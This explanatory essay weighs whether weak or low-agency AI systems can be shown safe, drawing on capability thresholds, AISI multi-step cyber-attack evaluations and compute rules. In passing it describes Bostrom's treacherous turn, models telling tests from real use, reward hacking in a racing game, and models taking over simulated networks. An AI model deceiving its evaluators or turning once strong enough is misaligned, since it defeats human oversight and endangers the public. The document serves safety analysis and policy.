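# Whether AI systems below some level of intelligence or agency can be shown safe

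## What it would mean for a weak system to be safe

Most research on AI safety concerns the strongest systems and whether people can keep control of them. A smaller debate concerns weak systems. Some people hold that an AI system poses no serious danger to society if it is weak or passive enough, or if it lacks a few particular abilities, such as copying itself. If they are right, regulators could leave a large class of systems alone, and a cautious developer would have a safe place to stop. Others disagree, on the grounds that very simple things already do great harm.

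Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, used this idea in a company policy that sorted AI systems into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The lowest level held systems with "no meaningful catastrophic risk", and the company's two examples were a language model from 2018 and a system that only plays chess. Few people would dispute either example, but it is harder to say what makes these systems safe, where the threshold lies, and how anyone would check a less obvious case.

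### The basic terms

A system's *capability* is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for what a system can do with ample resources and the best possible prompting, which may be well above what it usually does. Capability also depends on the task. A chess program can beat any human at chess but cannot write a sentence. General-purpose systems are uneven too, though less so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture.

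*Agency* is the degree to which a system pursues goals over time by acting on the world with little human direction. The usual test case is the thermostat, which compares the temperature it senses with a setting and switches the heating on or off. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a well-known 1995 textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat seems to qualify. Newer definitions are stricter. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because it only compares two temperatures and never appraises whether anything about the situation matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term "AI agent" for an AI that can plan, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps and interact with its environment, all with little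 or no human oversight.

Those properties come in degrees, and some researchers try to put numbers on them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades a system's causal impact on its environment, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 for the middle band. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) casts doubt on any such measure. It argues that whether a system has agency depends on how the observer has already chosen to define the system's boundary and what counts as causing its own actions, pursuing a goal and adapting. For example, there is hardly any agency within a boundary drawn around one thermostat, but a good deal more if the boundary takes in a utility's whole heating network, including the software that adjusts the settings. If this is right, a limit on agency means little unless it specifies those choices.

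*Affordances* are the tools, permissions, money and connections that people give a system, as opposed to the system's own capability. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers a particular creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a human and climbing to a toddler. A chatbot in a browser window can only show text to a person. If the same chatbot is connected to an email account, it can write to strangers. If it is allowed to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, it can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges, as Stix and colleagues point out. The underlying model (the trained program at the system's core) is the same in all three cases, so a safety claim has to cover the whole system, including its tools, and not only the model.

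*Societal risk* is a chance of harm large enough to damage a society as a whole. If an agent with a bank account pays a fraudulent invoice, only its owner loses money. But if a bank gives the same agent to ten million customers, and one fault makes every copy withdraw its owner's deposits on the same morning, the bank may fail and cause other banks to fail.

Writers set different thresholds for such harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines risks to society as any risk of significant harm to large groups of people. It reserves "catastrophic" for damage such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in losses or a serious breakdown of social and political order. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the word for even greater harms, like existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A system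 that poses no catastrophic risk in Anthropic's sense could still pose a risk of significant harm to large groups of people, so anyone who calls a system safe has to state which harm they are ruling out.

### The threshold claim

The claim at issue is this: there is a level *c* such that every system at or below *c*, in every realistic use, has less than a stated chance of causing societal harm. Write K(s) for the capability of a system s, u for a use of it, and ε for the stated chance over a stated period, such as a year. Then:

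∃c ∀s ∀u: K(s) ≤ c ⇒ P(societal harm | s, u) < ε

A claim about agency has the same shape, with a measure of agency in place of K.

The claim is trivially true if *c* can be very low, because a program that does nothing harms nobody. It becomes interesting only when *c* is high enough to include systems that people would want to use. Because the claim covers every system below *c*, a single one that causes societal harm in a realistic use refutes it for that *c*. This is why its opponents are interested in harmful things of very low intelligence, such as viruses.

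The formula also treats capability as one number. For jagged systems, K would have to be a profile of scores and *c* a set of ceilings, one for each ability that matters. Even that may fall short, because several moderate abilities might compound. Stix and colleagues note that developers usually set such ceilings one ability at a time and do not assess this effect. "Realistic use" also needs to be defined in advance. If a defender can dismiss each bad outcome afterwards as an unrealistic use, the claim that the system is safe cannot be refuted and has little content.

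If ε is zero, the claim is that weak systems carry no risk, and nobody can show that of a system that does anything at all. In practice, developers and regulators ask for acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. In a worked sketch, they set the limit, purely for illustration, at a chance of one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

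The limit of one in ten million a year applies to a whole deployment, with all its users together. If each of a million separate installations were allowed that same chance of causing the harm, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would cause it would be close to 10% a year. Nobody could confirm a one-in-ten-million figure by observation alone, because ordinary statistical confidence would require some thirty million years of operation without the harm, summed over all deployments. The case for safety therefore has to rest on reasons why the harm could not come about. An inability argument is an attempt to give such reasons, based on the claim that the system is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting.

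### Four questions that people run together

1. Does a safe level exist?
2. Does anyone know where it is?
3. Can anyone show that a given system lies below it?
4. Does the system stay below it?

The chess program invites a quick yes to all four, which makes it a poor guide to other cases.

The easiest claim to grant is that a safe level exists, since some level is low enough. Locating it is much harder, and a regulator cannot write it into a rule without knowing where it is. According to Stix and colleagues, researchers have no consensus on which capabilities a system would need to escape human control, which smaller abilities make these up, or at what point any of them becomes dangerous. Anthropic has moved away from basing its recommendations to the industry on fixed levels. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will settle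 whether a risk threshold has been passed, and it instead asks developers for a strong argument for safety at each threshold.

Buhl and colleagues stress that a developer who relies on a capability threshold must both show that the system falls below it and justify the threshold by arguing that systems below it are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. Observed behaviour is only limited evidence that a system falls below the threshold. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of a card player who makes better decisions than their opponent but loses with a bad hand. An onlooker who saw only the result would misjudge the player.

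AI tests have this problem and a worse one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A truly weak system probably cannot make that distinction, which somewhat supports the threshold claim. But a tester who relies on this is assuming the weakness that the test was supposed to establish.

The last question arises because a system's level can change after the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes two simple ways this can happen without any change to the model's parameters. A database can supply information that was missing from the model's training, and an outside service can carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. The paper also acknowledges that more resources do not always mean more danger, since some are useless for the task at hand and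 others improve monitoring. But operators widen access over time, so the limits in force on the first day are incomplete evidence about later limits.

In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin that covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, together with further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computing effort. Once a system has used up the margin, the developer must make the case again. A verdict of "safe" is therefore temporary, and somebody must be able to enforce the requirement to renew it.

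### Three routes to harm

A system can contribute to societal harm by acting on its own, by serving a person who misuses it, or through many uses that add up to harm though none looks alarming by itself. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI along roughly these lines, into malfunctions (which also include unreliability), malicious use and systemic risks. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic named only misuse and autonomous action as sources of catastrophic risk.

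Weakness protects against some kinds of harm more than others. Low agency makes it harder for a system to cause harm on its own, because a system that takes no step without an instruction cannot carry out a plan. It protects much less against misuse, where the human supplies the goal and the persistence, and the danger depends on whether the system adds something the human lacked. Testing the model alone does not settle how much it adds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some misuse appears only after deployment, when someone builds the model into an agent, steers it through a series of harmless-looking tasks or combines it with other agents.

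Where harm accumulates across many uses, the strength of the individual system may hardly matter compared with how many people use it and how far they rely on it. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. They report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If people consulted a mediocre, slightly biased system on that scale before an election or a bank run, it might do damage that no test of a single conversation would reveal. An argument that covers only autonomous action therefore leaves most of the threshold claim unproved.

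### Why less capable need not mean less dangerous

The claim also assumes that if systems at level *c* are safe, everything below *c* is safe too. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a reason to doubt this. Bostrom imagines automation spreading over some decades. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and investigators blame its software's poor judgement. As navigation systems become smarter, cars have fewer accidents, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Bostrom accepts that weak systems become safer as they get smarter, but argues that once systems are smart, "smarter is more dangerous."

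For a fixed job such as driving a truck, risk falls as capability rises, at least at first. A system that notices a pedestrian at twenty metres is plainly more dangerous than one that notices her at a hundred in the same truck. A safety rule would therefore need to set a minimum level of capability as well as a maximum.

Defenders of the threshold claim can reply that nobody would put such a bad driver in charge of a truck. Perhaps so, but then the safety comes from people's choice of job for the system, not from its weakness. Stix and colleagues treat that choice as central. They distinguish a military system that only transliterates archive documents from one used for targeting, although both belong to the same institution. Defenders can also reply that bad drivers kill one or two people at a time, which is terrible but not societal harm. This reply is better, but it weakens when a whole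 fleet runs the same software and can fail in the same way on the same day.

Bostrom himself argued that good behaviour in weak systems does not justify trusting strong ones. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with unwelcome goals cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016, gives another reason for doubt, which does not involve deceit. An AI with only ordinary human powers, told to cure cancer, has no better option than medical research, so its good conduct is poor evidence of what it would do with more options. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016, as *Treacherous Turn* records, that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. Whoever is right, this dispute is about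 systems that grow stronger. A system that stays below *c* would never make the treacherous turn, so the remaining question is whether it will stay there.

### Four positions

Some people argue that weak systems cannot do catastrophic harm because they lack the skill to cause it, even when asked. Others think the danger comes from agency, so a system may know a great deal and still be safe as long as it does not pursue goals in the world. Some go further and accept a human-level system, one that does most mental work about as well as a competent person, provided that it cannot modify itself, make working copies of itself or coordinate with other systems. Critics of all these views argue that harm does not require intelligence, as viruses and insects show, so a low score for capability or agency does not guarantee safety.

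## The view that weak systems cannot do catastrophic harm

People who hold the first position can accept that weak systems do some harm, but they argue that a catastrophe takes a long chain of hard steps and that a system that fails at any one of them fails altogether. To black out a country, for example, an attacker has to get into an electricity company's network, find the machines that control the grid, work out how to operate them, and keep control while engineers try to restore the supply. A system that did most of this very well but could not operate the control machines would break into the network without causing a blackout.

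This mechanism explains why there might be a capability threshold below which the chance of societal harm falls sharply rather than gradually.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a plan has n steps, the system gets through each one with probability p, and success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. Then:

P(finish) = pⁿ

For a plan of 32 steps, the results are as follows.

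| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3% |
| 95% | about 19% |
| 98% | about 52% |
| 99% | about 72% |

In the table, a system that gets 90% of steps right almost never finishes the task. Raising that rate to 98%, which might look like a modest gain on a test of single steps, makes the system about fifteen times as likely to finish. If weak systems are safe because they rarely finish, slightly better ones may not be.

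The formula also assumes that the system gets one try at each step. If it can notice a failure and try once more with the same chance of success, its chance of completing each step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing the plan rises from 3.4% to 72%. It could also repeat the whole plan. If it made 100 independent attempts, each with a 3.4% chance of success, it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

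Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that real attempts are not independent, because an intruder who sets off an alarm rarely gets ninety-nine more tries at the same target. But then the safety comes partly from whoever responds to the alarm, as well as from the system's weakness. The answer is also less convincing when there are thousands of similar targets whose owners never share information about attacks.

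Their argument is much stronger if the system cannot do some step necessary for catastrophic harm at all. Every attempt then fails for the same reason, so a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Anyone who relies on this argument has to know which step the system cannot do, and that nobody else will do it for the system.

### What happened on a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an exercise of exactly this length. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. To extract data from a protected database, the model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and analyze unfamiliar software.

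For a while, results in this field fit the chain argument. In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and matched the humans on simple one-step problems, but the humans far outperformed them on the final multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares two models on The Last Ones, each with a budget of ten million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8.

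With up to ten times that budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half the chain, but never finished. In April 2026, AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing three times in ten would imply about 96.3% reliability at each step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished six times in ten, which would imply about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate.

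The steps differ in difficulty, though. If they were equally hard and each run stopped at its first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, should have finished about one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs. That could be bad luck, since the chance of none in ten would be about 9%, but estimates of human effort also suggest that the later steps are harder. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, which represented only about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need, so more than half of the work lay in the last ten steps. AISI has since put the whole exercise at 20 hours, so the human estimate is rough too.

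The estimated chance that a system completes an attack also depends on how one counts the steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the 32 steps fall into 9 milestones. A system that is 90% reliable at each of 32 steps finishes 3% of the time, but one that is 90% reliable at each of 9 milestones finishes 39% of the time. Either system could fairly be said to get "each stage right nine times in ten". So nobody can establish that a system is safe by listing many steps and guessing a reliability for each, and someone has to run the system through the whole chain instead.

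A short chain of steps can also be harder than a long one. AISI's second exercise, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system in only 7 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. The newer version completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

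### Whether anyone was watching

None of this shows that a language model can cause a societal catastrophe. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. AISI gave the models access to it at the start, used no active defenders, and did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. Supporters of the view can fairly say that the exercise left out the detection and response that make repeated attempts fail.

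AISI's next exercise, "Zero Energy", dealt with part of this objection. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and automated protection on its machines. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

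In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

The result has substantial caveats, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's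 National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

AISI thinks its results understate the two models' abilities. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Even if the models are better than the test showed, a competent security team may still stop them.

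The older model's score matters more for the threshold claim. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and its successor solved it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol was too weak for this task, at least under those test conditions, but its score of zero did not show how close the next model was. AISI's experts, who had spent five months building the test, also misjudged this.

The success of these models limits how high *c* can be if the harm in question starts with breaking into a company. It does not refute a claim about weak models, because these are among the strongest in the world. Any safe gap may also be short, since AISI found that a recent open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the leading systems by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

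The biggest gap in the chain argument is the assumption that the system must do every step itself. Suppose a model can do 31 of the 32 steps in an attack but always fails at reverse engineering. It would never complete the attack alone, but it may help a criminal who is good at reverse engineering and mediocre at everything else carry out an attack he could not have managed without it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and we cannot infer this from its results for autonomous runs. The chain argument therefore covers at most one of the three routes to harm.

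### LeCun's house cat

The best-known holder of a view like this is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. When another researcher wrote about the urgency of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that first "we need to have the beginning of a hint" of how to design something smarter than a house cat. Econlib, an economics site, reproduces the exchange from an October 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article. TechSpot reports that when the newspaper asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

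A cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, and some capacity to reason and plan. LeCun thinks the language models of 2024 had none of these. He thinks their fluency misleads people because we are used to assuming that anyone who handles language well is clever. He says language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he does not say it is impossible. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still saw no viable path to human-level intelligence through language models.

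The comparison with a cat is fair as a warning about fluency, but it is a poor measure of danger because it ranks systems by abilities that many kinds of harm do not need. Breaking into computers, for example, does not require a cat's understanding of the physical world. AISI sets models exercises in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

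Memory and planning are more relevant, since an attack over many hours needs some of both, but a model may not need them in the form that a cat has them. In the runs on The Last Ones, the software around the model condensed the model's earlier work so that it could continue after its working memory would otherwise have filled up. This is crude compared with an animal's memory, but it was enough for the task. The successful runs also involved something that looks much like planning, and the harm does not depend on whether it was real planning.

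LeCun's list is more reassuring where a catastrophe requires physical work. A system that has to grow a pathogen or sabotage a pump will run into surprises that no text describes, and a poor grasp of the physical world would hold it back. But a person could do the physical work for it. So the cat comparison gives some reassurance about a system acting alone in the physical world, less about one acting on computers, and very little about one that assists a person.

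It is also unclear whether LeCun meant it as a safety threshold. He replied that there is no need to hurry to control superhuman machines when nobody knows how to build one. Someone can accept that and still worry about what existing models do to hospitals' computer systems.

### Assessments of takeover

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, took a more systematic approach in a 2024 article in *Risk Analysis*. He compared the language models of the time with the characteristics that earlier writers thought an AI might need to take over the world. The models fell well short. Baum thought that limits in deep learning might keep later models similarly incapable. But experts disagreed about those limits, and the models had already surprised people, so he allowed for some risk from future ones. He wanted governments to watch for warning signs and to hold back from more aggressive measures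 until any appeared.

Baum's version of the view is careful and weaker than the threshold claim, because he assessed only particular systems at a particular time against one outcome. His comparison needs repeating whenever the models change, which is why he paired it with monitoring.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes a bolder position. It argues that companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, partly because progress seemed to be slowing. It also argues that when narrow systems go wrong, even dire consequences stay within a particular domain. One of its examples is a program that learned to collect points in a racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing the race.

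The part about progress looks wrong now, at least in computer security. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI warns that it has few tasks at the longest lengths and that its trend line is not a forecast, but its figures show no sign of a slowdown.

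How much harm a narrow system can do depends on its domain. A program that goes wrong inside a racing game harms nobody, but harm confined to the electricity supply or the payment system can still damage a whole society. Toh and Jain (2026) allow for this in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for deciding who should have access to which AI systems. They would place a system used in critical infrastructure or financial markets in a stricter class than a general-purpose system of equal capability.

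### The bullseye argument

A more ambitious argument, the "bullseye" argument, covers even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a human-level system. To wipe out humanity, an AGI would need both the goal of doing so and the ability. Advocates of the argument say that most of the AGIs people could possibly build would lack the ability, which they compare to a tiny target.

They point out that about eight billion general intelligences already exist as human beings, and none of them could defeat all the others. They also expect AGIs to have flaws, because all complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed in conspiracy theories, which never hurt his chess. Developers will correct the flaws that interfere with a system's daily work, but they have no reason to correct those that would show up only in a war against humanity.

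An AGI cannot overcome every obstacle by reasoning alone. Some problems in physics and chemistry are too large for any computer to solve exactly, so a system trying to invent a weapon would have to run experiments, which take time, can go wrong and can attract attention.

Even if few of the possible AGIs could take over, that is less reassuring if developers keep selecting for abilities that would help in a takeover. Companies want systems that can plan, write software, run large organisations and get people to cooperate, and many of these abilities would also be useful in a takeover. Supporters of the argument already accept similar reasoning about hostility. When told that most possible AGIs would be hostile, they reply that developers select for good behaviour, so we can learn little from the proportion of hostile minds among all possible minds. The same reasoning applies to ability.

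Supporters answer that humanity would learn from a flawed AGI that tried to conquer the world too early and failed. People would respond with better security, closer monitoring or a ban, so the next AGI would face a harder task. This could well happen, but in one version of the story a rogue AI kills ten million people before anyone stops it, and their deaths are treated as a useful warning. Under the definition that Buhl and colleagues use, tens of thousands of deaths are enough for a catastrophe, and ten million is hundreds of times more. The bullseye argument may give some reason to doubt that an early AGI could conquer the world, but it gives hardly any reason to think that such a system poses no societal risk.

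### How the view entered the rules

Despite these difficulties, rule-makers need some way to leave weak systems alone. Nobody wants to audit every spam filter.

The AI companies' own rules came closest to the pure form of this view. Anthropic's 2023 policy exempted systems at its lowest safety level because they were too weak to do catastrophic harm, and reserved its safeguards for the levels above. The company now relies less on fixed levels and more on arguments for safety, so an exempt system is one that needs only a short argument to show it is safe.

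OpenAI's rules contain something like the chain argument. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, from beginning to end, when given only a general goal. A model that completes most of such an attack and then gets stuck does not meet the second condition. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026. Yet Irregular found that the same model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so the classification depends a good deal on what "hardened" means.

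Thresholds like these give a *c*, but they also need an ε, the amount of risk that is acceptable below the threshold, and companies rarely state one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

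The European Union's AI Act places almost no duties on most AI systems, a class commonly called "minimal risk". The European Commission's usual examples are spam filters and video games. The law sorts such systems mainly by what people use them for, so the class reflects lawmakers' judgment that certain uses are harmless enough, not that weak systems are. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk however simple it is, while a much cleverer one that controls the enemies in a video game does not.

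General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act applies a different test to them, one that is close to a test of capability. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A 2023 order by President Biden set a reporting threshold in the United States at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same figure. Regulators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards, which nobody can do for a model's ability to break into a power station.

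### Whether a compute line stays put

The number of operations is only a proxy for capability, and a given number produces a more capable model as developers learn to train more efficiently. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of g every year, a model that needs C operations today will need C/gᵗ after t years. If g is 3, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, in three years. A developer could then build a system as capable as those the EU had in mind with less than a twentieth of the computation that triggers the presumption.

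At the same rate, what took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ after about two years. The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds therefore amounts to only roughly two years of technical progress.

Nobody knows g precisely. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The next table shows how these rates would affect the European line.

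| Time for the computation to halve | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years for what took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months (images) | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months (language, slow end) | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months (language, central) | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months (language, fast end) | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²² |

The compute a language model needs to reach a given level of capability falls to about a sixth of its original amount in three years by the slowest estimate, and to about 1/25 of that by the fastest. A regulator who wanted a compute threshold to represent a constant level of capability would have to keep lowering it, without knowing quite how fast.

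These estimates cover training only. Operators can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer. On AISI's attack exercises, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. A threshold based on training computation does not account for this, because a model's training figure stays the same however long a user lets it attack a network.

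Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. In 2024, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training computation is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. They also called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and said that regulators should use it to decide which models to examine more closely, with the choice of safeguards depending on the results. Toh and Jain reach a similar position. In their scheme, a large amount of training computation can move a model into a stricter class, but a small amount cannot exempt a model that looks dangerous for other reasons, such as how autonomously it acts.

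This is a good defence of the thresholds, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that models below them are safe. A threshold can be a useful filter even if it misses some dangerous models, as long as somebody is prepared to examine those too. The EU's law partly provides for this by allowing the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10²⁵, and to change that figure as training becomes more efficient.

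Toh and Jain would let anyone download the least capable models on their scale, although they report that researchers stripped the safety training from one large open model for less than $200. They accept this because the worst that a weak model could do without its safeguards is "limited". Safety then depends entirely on that judgement about the model's capability, and a low compute figure cannot establish how capable the model is.

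## The view that agency is what must be kept low

Limiting the capability of AI systems makes them less useful, because the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps engineers and doctors. Some researchers would therefore limit agency instead. In their view, a system could have more knowledge of chemistry than any chemist and still be safe, as long as it only answered questions and had no goals of its own.

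In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted "tool" AI with "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the driving. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) draws the same distinction in terms of harm. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, for example by running malicious code that a chatbot wrote, while an agent can break into a website itself.

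### What agency consists of

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
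- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the distant future.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, and the person may no longer be able to choose which papers matter. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues consider them autonomous but not agents.

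Adding the four characteristics up into a danger score would be a mistake. A chess program scores high on three of them, because it needs no instructions beyond the rules, pursues a single objective and plans many moves ahead, but it affects only the game. A chatbot that advises a finance minister might score low on all four, even though the minister's decisions affect a whole country. Anyone who wants to limit agency has to say which of the characteristics the limit applies to.

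### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks what a system would need for its pursuit of power to endanger humanity. He concentrates on systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which also describes the other two properties, gives scientific research, military strategy and persuasion as examples of such tasks. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people.

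The argument needs each property for a different reason. Without advanced capability, a system might try to gain power but would probably fail, though the attempt could still do damage. Without agentic planning, it might know exactly how coups succeed but never start one. Without strategic awareness, it could plan very well towards a goal but never consider power as a means. The chess program lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world contains no electricity supply and no people who might switch it off.

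A system that lacks one of these properties cannot cause a catastrophe in the way Carlsmith describes. It could still be unsafe, because his argument covers systems that seek power for themselves and leaves out people who use a system to do harm. Carlsmith also notes that the advanced capability may belong to many smaller systems working together, so checking each one separately could miss it. He adds that the tasks that bring power can change as society and technology change, so a system could become dangerous in this sense even if the system itself stays the same.

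For language models, planning looks like the easiest of the three to withhold. A model trained on human writing learns a great deal about politics, war and business, so it would be hard to make it knowledgeable without also teaching it why power is useful. Developers have more choice over whether the model makes plans and carries them out.

### Aguirre's tiers

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to stop anyone from building systems that match or exceed top human ability on all three, and companies to build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one.

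Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Driverless cars and trading bots meet this test. A system is strongly general if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and strongly intelligent if it performs at expert level at whatever it does best. He combines the three properties in a scale of risk tiers, with stricter rules for systems that have more of them. His table defines a safety case as a developer's argument demonstrating that the risk stays within a permitted limit.

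| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of the safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and other controls |
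| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

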